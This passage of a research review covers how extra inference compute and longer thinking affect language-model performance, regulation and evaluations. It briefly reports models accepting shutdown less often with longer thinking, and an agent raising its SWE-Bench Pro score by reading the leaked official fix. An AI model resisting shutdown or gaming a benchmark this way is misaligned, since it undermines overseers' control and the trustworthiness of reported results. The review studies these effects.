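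In August 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a newer estimate by Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow in its governance programme. The analysis doesn't necessarily represent the institute's view. Ruiloba Portilla combined public test results with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, grouped the models by training compute and by the number of tokens they generated, and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

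The estimate compares how many tokens different groups of models needed to reach 70% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to the analysis, models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needed about 25 (10^1.4) times as many tokens as models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, so *a* is about 0.71. However, the token counts given in the text, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only 14, which would make *a* 0.86.

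Both versions compare tokens rather than FLOP. Models with less training compute are usually smaller and need less compute per token. If parameter count grows with the square root of training compute, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about a third as much compute per token. The 25-fold difference in tokens then becomes an 8-fold difference in FLOP, and the 14-fold difference becomes less than 5-fold. This raises a to 1.1 and 1.5 respectively. The correction is rough because many recent models are smaller than Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, but it is larger than the difference between the two token figures.

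| Evidence | Factor in training | Factor in inference | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, search in Hex | 10 | 15 | 0.85 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, tree search | 40 | 40 | 1.0 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, removing parameters after training | about 10 | about 10 | about 1 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, repeated attempts with costly checking | 10 | 28 | 0.69 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, repeated attempts with cheap checking | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 |
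| Villalobos and Atkinson, smaller model with more training text | 16 | 5 | 1.7 |
| MIRI, stated result in tokens | 10 | 25 | 0.71 |
| MIRI, from the token counts in the text | 10 | 14 | 0.86 |

Most of the estimates lie between 0.5 and 1. The formula for dividing spending gives training 67% of the total at 0.5 and 50% at 1. The rows measure different things, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. In Hex, a trained network guides the search towards good moves, while repeated attempts at a question don't learn from each other. Checking that takes little compute has the lowest exponent in the table but by far the widest range.

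MIRI's figure doesn't come from a controlled experiment, so the models with more training compute may also have better data or newer training methods. Developers of closed models also rarely disclose how much compute they used. The same analysis makes a closer comparison between two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. Ruiloba Portilla compared how much each model's score rose between its low and high effort settings. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools to help customers, the smaller model gained more.

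The larger model generally had the advantage on harder tests. This agrees with Snell and colleagues' finding that extra thinking is a poor substitute for training on problems the small model can rarely solve. But each comparison uses only two effort settings per model, so the exact ratios could easily be wrong.

### Laws that classify models by training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need special oversight. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order used 10²⁶. Regulators can apply these thresholds without knowing how people will use a model, and the great majority of models fall below them.

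Ord argued in February 2025 that longer thinking undermines this approach. With a = 0.7, using 10,000 times more inference compute has about the same effect as using 10^(0.7 × 4), or about 630, times more training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, well below either threshold, could then perform almost as well as one trained with 10²⁷.

This would be practical for a small number of important tasks. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has about 91 billion parameters. If it normally writes 1,000 tokens per task, using 10,000 times as much compute takes 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per task. The user could run about 550,000 such tasks before using as much compute as the training run.

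Ord's example assumes that the exchange rate holds over the whole range, though he acknowledged that many techniques stop helping well before the end of it. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that when answers are hard to check, repeated attempts could replace up to a factor of 10 in training compute, so the model in Ord's example would perform like one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. Tree search could replace up to a factor of 40, and they thought that extra inference might in some cases match a model trained with 100 times more compute. When answers are easy to check reliably, as with a program that must pass a set of tests, repeated attempts could replace up to a factor of 1,000, the same as in Ord's example.

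If a regulator counted inference compute as well, the total would depend on what each user does with the model, so the same model could be above the threshold for one user and below it for another. As a possible compromise, Ord suggests a lower threshold for models trained to use long thinking. He notes that this would make the rules more complicated and the boundaries less clear.

Ruiloba Portilla's analysis for MIRI supports only part of Ord's argument. MIRI's governance team has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²², so it matters whether longer thinking can make up for the missing training. Test scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every period, though on most tests the number of tokens at which scores peaked had grown over time. Models with more training compute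 also scored higher at any number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds are still useful, but that regulators should set them low enough to allow for the gains from longer thinking and adjust them over time.

The analysis is less reassuring about Ord's second concern, that developers could train new models on the results of long thinking. The cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of tests was falling by a median factor of 73 per year, which makes it much cheaper to generate such training material. This estimate is very uncertain, and other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000. MIRI's proposal separately limits training after the main run to 10²³ FLOP. The European threshold would count this compute too, but Ord points out that the law requires oversight only once a company deploys the model, so a developer could use a much stronger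 model internally without outsiders knowing.

The plateaus in MIRI's data also come from models that worked through each test once. Villalobos and Atkinson found the thousandfold range for repeated attempts with a checker, a technique Ruiloba Portilla did not study.

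## Experiments that make one model think longer

The experiments above compared models of different sizes to measure how far thinking can replace training. Someone who already has a model only needs to know whether more thinking will improve its performance on a given task. To test this, researchers keep the model and questions fixed and vary the number of attempts or the length of the thinking.

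### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

In 2024, before reasoning models were on sale, the simplest way to add inference compute was to ask a model the same question many times. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had two of Meta's Llama 3 models make 10,000 independent attempts at each of several hundred problems in mathematics and programming. On the MATH benchmark, the smaller model got at least one answer right on 82.9% of problems with 100 attempts and on 98.4% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, a far weaker model, went from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. But repetition didn't help when a model lacked the ability altogether. On a set of competitive programming problems, no Pythia model wrote a working program in 10,000 attempts.

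The group then tried to pick out the right answers without the answer key, using a majority vote, a second model that scored each answer, and a vote weighted by those scores. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts took a hundred times more compute and produced at least one right answer for another 15% of the problems. But the largest gain from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%, or about one more problem out of 128.

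Lucky guesses don't explain this gap. The group read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to school mathematics problems and found it sound in more than 90% of cases, so a better checker could have used the reasoning to help identify correct answers.

Software tests can pick out correct attempts automatically. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software repairs, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts per problem from the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt each from GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. But the tests gave inconsistent results for the same program on 11.3% of the repair problems, and they rejected solutions known to be correct on 35 of 122 programming problems.

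### Why wrong answers tend to be longer

A reasoning model's long answers are more often wrong than its short ones. That alone doesn't show that long thinking is harmful, because harder questions lead to both longer thinking and more mistakes. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 95% right, and writes 15,000 on hard ones and gets 30% right. Its long answers are much less accurate, even if thinking less would have lowered its score on the hard questions to 10%.

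Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, avoided this problem by comparing answers to the same question. They had four open reasoning models answer each question 20 times, then scored the shortest answer, the longest and one chosen at random. These are the averages for three mathematics contests with 30 problems each:

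| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

Harder questions took more thinking, up to 2.9 times as many tokens as easy ones. But among mathematics problems of similar difficulty, correct answers were shorter on average than wrong ones. On the hardest third of the GPQA science questions, however, correct answers were as long as wrong ones or slightly longer.

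A long answer may still be a symptom of trouble rather than its cause. A model that has made a mistake may keep going because its results don't fit together, and cutting it off would only produce the wrong answer sooner. Hassid and colleagues counted words that suggest a change of direction, such as "wait" and "alternatively". R1-32B used them 95 times on average in correct mathematics answers and 352 times in wrong ones. The difference usually remained when they compared answers of similar length.

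Length can help choose between answers even if it is only a symptom. The group started several attempts at once, stopped them all when the first three had finished thinking, and took a vote among those three. With about 100,000 thinking tokens per question, this beat an ordinary vote by about four percentage points for R1-670B. Training on short answers helped much less. The group fine-tuned a model on the 1,000 questions from Muennighoff and colleagues, using either the shortest of ten worked answers to each question or a random one. The version trained on the shortest answers scored 57.9% on the contests, compared with 56.3% for the version trained on random ones, and used 5.8% fewer tokens.

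### Tasks designed to make long thinking backfire

To find out whether longer thinking causes mistakes, researchers have to vary the length themselves. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to think within budgets of different sizes. They also let the models think freely, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length of thinking. This second method leaves the same doubt about whether longer thinking causes the mistakes as the comparison by Hassid and colleagues.

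The simplest task is to count two fruits, an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contains irrelevant statistics or program code. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without thinking. With larger thinking budgets, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distraction was statistics, and to about 80% when it was code. Its thinking often included the simple answer but then returned to the irrelevant material. With longer thinking, OpenAI's o3 kept about the same accuracy on the statistics version and improved on the code version.

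DeepSeek's R1 shows why a link between longer answers and lower accuracy doesn't prove that longer thinking causes errors. With five distractions, its accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. Asking it to think longer produced no such fall. The model probably wrote longer answers when it was already confused.

A variant of the task imitates famous puzzles. One question mentions a room in which two people probably share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models often began to solve the birthday problem instead of answering "one". Adding irrelevant sentences made o3 more accurate, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

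Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation to the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 thought for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Showing it examples of 8 or 16 students with their grades largely corrected this.

On logic puzzles with many linked clues, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and recovered as the requested budget grew. But when the models chose the length of their own answers, the longer answers were less accurate.

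Gema and colleagues also asked models whether they would accept being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted in 60% of its answers with little thinking and in 47% with long thinking, while o3's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend. Still, developers who test a model's behaviour at one thinking length can't assume it will be the same at another.

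Longer thinking did not hurt performance on standard arithmetic tests. The researchers were looking for tasks where it would, so their results don't show how common such tasks are in ordinary use.

### Puzzles that grow until the model fails

A group at Apple used puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose four:

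- Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time and never a larger disk onto a smaller one. It takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue pieces in a row swap sides, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves with n pieces of each colour.
- River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.
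- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with versions that don't think first, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, at equal inference compute. The versions without thinking did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, but thinking gave a clear advantage on puzzles of medium size. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write fewer thinking tokens, although they had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The researchers suggested that reasoning models might be approaching a fundamental barrier.

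*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, disputed this. The River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat have no solution, yet models scored zero for failing to solve them. Tower of Hanoi answers are so long that, at about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. Lawsen conceded that most models failed before nine disks, well below that limit, but pointed out that models sometimes stopped early and wrote that they didn't want to make the list of moves too long.

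A small and constant error rate would also look like a sudden collapse, because each added disk doubles the number of moves. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time and never corrects a mistake:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

This is roughly what happened to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly perfect at five disks and began to fail at about eight. But this doesn't explain why the same model failed a solvable River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model had seen few examples of that puzzle in training.

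Lawsen also asked several models, including the newer Claude Opus 4 and o3, for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Writing this program is a textbook exercise, so the test shows that the models knew the method, not that they could carry out 32,767 moves without a mistake. Later evidence has weakened the case for a fundamental barrier. To earn its near-perfect scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games described earlier, GPT-6 Astra had to work out unfamiliar rules and then plan with them, though those scores don't show how many disks it could move in a single answer.

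### Effort levels in current models

The most thorough recent comparison is by Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. They ran eight current models at every effort level they could afford, with ten attempts at each problem of the 2026 AIME and four at each GPQA question. The table gives average accuracy for the six models with a low setting and complete results:

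| Model | AIME, low | AIME, highest tested | GPQA, low | GPQA, highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 96.7% | 81.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.7% | 97.0% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7% | 99.7% | 91.0% | 93.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.3% | 97.3% | 78.8% | 90.0% |
| Inkling | 77.7% | 94.3% | 65.3% | 87.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% | 90.7% | 84.2% | 94.3% |

All six did better at the highest level, and the gains were largest for models with low starting scores. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 96.3% on AIME at low effort and 95.3% at its maximum. Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher on AIME with thinking off (79.7%) than at low effort, perhaps because it then worked through the problem in its visible answer.

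Models also failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. At medium effort, Inkling solved 21 GPQA questions that it had missed at low effort, but missed 5 that it had solved. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5 tasks and lost 8 when effort rose from "high" to "xhigh".

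Chance alone produces losses like these. If an agent has a 60% chance of solving a task at either effort level, it will succeed at the lower level and fail at the higher one 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4). Even if more effort raises its chance to 80%, this still happens 12% of the time. Repeated attempts reduce these chance losses but don't eliminate them. If a model answers a question correctly a quarter of the time at both levels, there is a 22% chance that it will succeed at least once in four attempts at one level and fail all four at the next.

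The balance of gains and losses is more informative. If effort made no difference, each task whose result changed would be equally likely to improve or get worse. A split at least as uneven as Inkling's 21 to 5 would then occur less than 1% of the time, so its improvement is almost certainly real. A split at least as uneven as Sol's 8 to 5 would occur 58% of the time, so it is no evidence of harm.

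Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per level, and they describe the losses as observed reversals rather than proven declines. They also analysed published results for 113 longer programming tasks with four runs at each level. In those results, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between "high" and "xhigh", and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 36% of the time. Overall, they found that losses occurred at about the rate expected from chance. Showing that more effort lowers the success rate on one task from 80% to 60% would take roughly 80 runs at each level.

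A few declines are harder to attribute to chance. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, raising effort from low to high increased Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% on 200 questions but lowered a Gemini model's from 15.5% to 8.0%. The results for single types of apparatus are much weaker evidence. For example, on one type, Sol's score fell from 70% to 50%, a difference of only two questions out of ten.

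Cost increased much more consistently. GPT-5.6 Sol cost 2.5 times as much at "xhigh" as at low effort on Terminal-Bench tasks that it solved at every level. Across all models and benchmarks, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Letting the models choose their own level from the task description didn't avoid this, because their choices were no more consistently useful than random ones.

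Starting at low effort and repeating only the failures at the highest level cut the median cost by 41.5% on GPQA and 25.3% on AIME, compared with always using the highest level. Sun and colleagues calculated this from runs they had already made and counted a task as solved if either run had solved it, so the method couldn't score lower than the highest level alone. The method also requires a way to check whether the first answer is right. For GPQA, that was the answer key, which a real user wouldn't have.

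### Choosing stocks

Some decisions can't be checked until much later. Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, asked three inexpensive models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google to rank 100 American stocks on each of 241 trading days in 2024. The models received price data, news, or news with company names removed. A simulated portfolio bought the ten highest-ranked stocks and bet against the ten lowest, held each position for five days and paid trading costs. For each model and type of input, only the thinking level changed.

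The experiment produced 808,800 predictions, but those made on the same day were not independent, because the same market movements affected them all. Chen and Wang therefore compared daily portfolio returns, which gave them 241 observations for each test. They made nine comparisons between low thinking and little or none. Returns were higher with low thinking in six of the nine, but all nine results were consistent with no effect. The largest estimate was a gain of 6.2 basis points (0.062 percentage points) a day, with a 95% confidence interval of −7.2 to 19.6 basis points.

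This falls well short of showing that thinking has no effect. The pair considered a gain of 0.25 basis points a day worth having, but even their most precise test could reliably detect only effects of about 6.2 basis points a day or more, around 16 percentage points a year. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of days, so reliably detecting a gain of 0.25 basis points a day would take about 600 years of similar data.

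OpenAI's model also used very few thinking tokens: 371,323 in total, or about 92 for each low-effort request to score 25 stocks. DeepSeek's model averaged about 22,000 per request when thinking was on. The OpenAI results therefore provide little evidence about long thinking.

Chen and Wang repeated the requests for 48 of the dates to see whether the effects were stable. With masked news, low thinking changed the OpenAI model's return by +5.8, −6.7 and −2.4 basis points a day in three runs. Thinking lowered the DeepSeek model's return in all three runs, by an average of 9.0 basis points a day, and the confidence interval excluded zero. However, all three runs covered the same 68 days of returns, and the same comparison over the full year gave an estimated gain of 1.4 basis points a day, so the loss may not hold for other days.

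### Which tasks benefit

Longer thinking is most likely to help when the answer follows from the information in the question through several steps, and the model can take those steps but doesn't yet do so reliably. Contest mathematics and medium-sized puzzles fit this description. Longer thinking helps little when the model is already nearly always right or lacks the skill altogether. Thinking also can't supply missing information. Most of the simulated stock portfolios lost money with or without it, which suggests that the inputs contained little that could predict returns.

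Longer thinking is most likely to do harm when the obvious answer is right and the prompt contains tempting but irrelevant material. Removing that material or adding a few solved examples may help more than changing the thinking budget. Models also differ so much that users should test a sample of their own tasks at two budget levels, running each task several times at each level.

For an agent, the effort level also changes how many calls the model makes. On tasks that it solved at every level, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with thinking off and 5.4 at low effort, so the work was 4.6 times as expensive with thinking off. An experiment that allows only one call can't detect this effect, because thinking can't reduce the number of calls.

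More effort can also raise an agent's score by leading it to find an existing answer instead of solving the problem. In SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repair tasks, the project's history sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at "xhigh", and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model scored 59.1% at both levels. They used only 44 tasks, so they could have missed a modest real gain.

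Other tests of agents do show gains. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on scientific experiments, the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more effort, while several other models did not. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that work with company data, found that GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each increase in effort, gaining 1.9 to 11.5 points from "high" to "extra-high". Qwen 3.8 Max scored slightly lower above medium effort, though the drop was small enough to be chance. It has a shorter context window than the other models and was the only one to run out of context, which happened in 65 runs. Longer thinking fills the window sooner and leaves less room for tool results.

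## Evaluations that raise the budget step by step

An agent that fails a test may lack the ability, or it may have run out of tokens. To find out which, an evaluator can allow far more tokens than usual and record when in the run the agent succeeds. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Published scores rarely settle the question, because 42 of the 61 sources that the group checked for results on the same tests gave no token limit.

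### Budgets of up to 100 million tokens

The main experiment used six models: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All ran at high effort, with up to 16,000 thinking tokens per request. The five benchmarks covered command-line work (Terminal-Bench), software repair (SWE-Bench Pro), advanced mathematics (FrontierMath), expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE) and medical conversations (HealthBench).

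The group added earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests, which brought the total to 12 models. One test has 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which an agent has to break into a system and find hidden text. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network.

Each run had a limit of 5 million to 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, counting everything the model read and wrote. The software compacted the conversation when it passed 130,000 tokens. The agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In half the runs of the main experiment, the software confirmed only that the answer had been saved. In the other half, the agent received *oracle feedback*, which showed whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. A separate model ended the run if three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing.

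### Where the curves flatten

The table compares each benchmark's cap with the top of the range that other evaluators typically use. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget, upper end | Cap in this study | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 12 |
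| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9 |
| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues concluded that the two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, have little room for improvement beyond typical budgets. But the gain on Terminal-Bench is small mainly because the typical budget is already close to the token cap. Scores there rose nearly as fast as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving when they reached the cap. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro had come much closer to levelling off.

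AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, gives a much larger figure for the same two benchmarks, a gain of about 25% between 1 and 10 million tokens. (AISI doesn't specify whether this means percentage points.) The two results are compatible because most of that range lies within the budgets evaluators commonly allow, which are the equivalent of 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens on Terminal-Bench and 0.5 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. An evaluator who set a budget at the bottom of either range would miss much of what the models can do.

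On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. The agents had no tools on HealthBench, but they also had none on HLE, where scores kept rising well past the typical budget. McFadyen and colleagues mention other possible reasons for the HealthBench plateau, including gaps in the models' medical knowledge and limits of the grading.

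On the capture-the-flag cyber tasks, by contrast, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

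These long runs cost only about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Whether they are good value depends on the *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In AISI's illustration, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every run used its full allowance, each success would take 40 million tokens at the small budget and 167 million at the large one. Many short runs would then be cheaper per success, unless only a long run could solve the task. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success on difficult tasks first fell as the budget grew and then rose, as more of the extra tokens went to runs that had already gone wrong.

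The left-hand ends of all these curves may understate what agents can do with a small budget, because they come from agents that had a large one. METR (2026), a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, points out that someone with a week to work plans differently from someone with a day. An agent that knew it had only a million tokens might do better than the first million tokens of a long run suggest.

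### One long run or several short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also used their recorded runs to compare giving the whole budget to one run with giving a tenth of it to each of ten runs. They counted a task as solved if any run solved it.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Total tokens above which ten runs did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
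| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

The scores are averages at each benchmark's cap. For HealthBench, which awards partial credit, "solved" means scoring above the median. On the last three benchmarks, an agent has to explore files or run programs before it can make progress, so splitting a small budget across runs leaves each one too short.

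The large gains on HealthBench and HLE are partly due to runs stopping early. On these benchmarks, nearly all the runs without feedback ended because the agent was repeating itself, with most of their tokens unspent. Ten such runs would use about ten times as many tokens as one. The comparison therefore favours parallel runs, because it matches the token allowance rather than the compute used.

Newer models gained less from parallel runs than older models did on every benchmark. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with a single long run.

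An agent can still run for too long. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes or speeding up a program. These problems have no final answer, but software scores every submission, so the researchers could follow an agent's progress and compare it with independent attempts. If one person makes n attempts and another makes m, the best attempt is equally likely to be any of the n + m, so the first person's odds of winning are n to m. On the Elo scale, this is a lead of 400 × log₁₀(n / m), so ten times as many attempts always adds 400 points.

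All four agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens. At small budgets, several gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase, which means they were building on their earlier work. By the largest budgets, the gains of all four had fallen below 400 in the combined results, so starting afresh would have been a better use of the next tokens. Liu and colleagues used the point where gains fall below 400 to decide how to divide 100 million tokens on a packing problem. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, equivalent to winning 82% and 89% of comparisons. The best human contestants in a programming competition did not slow down in this way and overtook the agents within days.

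One reason for the slowdown may be that an agent keeps refining a poor plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes agents that trained other models and used their tokens to refine the strategy they started with. On two easier benchmarks, they used an average of 0.9 million and 3.7 million tokens for each extra percentage point. On AIME, they used about 14 million more tokens to get one more correct answer, which could have been chance.

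### What the answer key adds

Letting agents submit again raised the success rate on all five main benchmarks, by 6 points on FrontierMath and up to 17 on HLE. Oracle feedback made the most difference on HLE, where resubmission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback had no clear effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks. Agents on Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath can run code to test their ideas, so they may already have much of the information that feedback would provide.

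Even in the runs without feedback, scoring depended on the answer key, because a run counted as solved if any of its submissions was right, even though the agent didn't know which one. This measures coverage, as in the experiments of Brown and colleagues with 10,000 attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a working fix kept it.

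*InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, shows how much an answer key can add to a score. GPT-5.6 Terra attempted each task three times. Combining the three results without the key changed the average score by −0.2 or +0.5 points, depending on the method. Using the key to choose the best of the three added 4.5 points, though the model's ability was unchanged.

Oracle feedback is realistic for tasks that come with a checker, such as a program with a full set of tests. For an expert question on HLE, it would have to come from a user who already knows the answer. The group removed HLE's multiple-choice questions because an agent with feedback could have tried every option. It also checked whether the model grading HLE might accept a wrong answer after enough tries. Measured against two stronger graders, the grading model accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong answers and rejected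 12% of the right ones, so lenient grading can't explain the gains.

To save money, the group used at most 100 tasks from each of the main benchmarks. For SWE-Bench Pro these were the first 100 of 731, and for HealthBench they came from a subset of hard cases. The absolute scores are therefore not comparable with published ones. The rise in score along a curve is less sensitive to this choice, because the tasks are the same at every budget. The rise on FrontierMath is less reliable because the group had only 12 problems. Each is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain of 11.7 points equals between one and two problems per model. The problems are also public, and newer models may have seen them in training.

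### Differences between model generations

A newer model might solve harder tasks, solve the same tasks more reliably, or solve them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separated these effects by fitting trends across the models' release dates. They counted a task as solvable by a model only if at least two runs solved it, to exclude lucky successes.

Reach grew on every benchmark analysed. From the oldest model to the newest, the chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by about 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the capture-the-flag tasks and 25 on Terminal-Bench, but by less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Token savings were less consistent. On capture-the-flag tasks they could solve, the newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest, but there was no clear saving on FrontierMath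 or HLE.

A comparison at a small budget can therefore miss much of the progress between generations, because tasks that only the newer model can solve often need many tokens. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set, which the averages don't show.

AISI's summary also states that newer models gain more from extra compute. The detailed results support this for capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, where each tenfold increase in compute helped newer models more once they had begun to solve tasks. The other three benchmarks showed little or no such trend. MIRI's analysis of public test results likewise found no consistent change in the gain per token over time. The claim seems to hold for long tasks that let an agent explore and test its work, but may not hold for tests in general.

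### How the budget changes time horizons

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI estimates how long each cyber task would take an expert, fits a curve to the model's success rates, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest.

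For its regular measurements, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains that without this cap the newest models succeed so often that their horizons become "impossible to calculate". At 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February, AISI had estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 4.7 months.

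The July summary repeats the calculation with larger budgets. Raising the cap from 2.5 to 50 million tokens moved the estimate for the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. One model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Twenty times the tokens therefore bought the best models seven times the horizon:

log 7 / log 20 ≈ 0.65

If the horizon grows as the 0.65th power of the budget, doubling it takes about 2.9 times as many tokens.

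The larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a trend that doubles every 4.7 months were 60% steeper, it would double every 2.9 months. The trends at both budgets can accurately describe the same models, since a cap affects the newest models most. Anyone making a forecast from time horizons should state which budget they assume.

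The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite described in May took 12 hours. Only six tasks took eight hours or more. The low-budget figure is also uncertain. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave AISI to test, solved all six on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, so a task's length is only a rough guide to whether a model will solve it.

Horizons from different evaluators are hard to compare for the same reasons. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research measured a horizon of about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. It used a budget of 2 million tokens and a success rate of 50%, compared with AISI's 80%.

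### How many tokens an hour of human work takes

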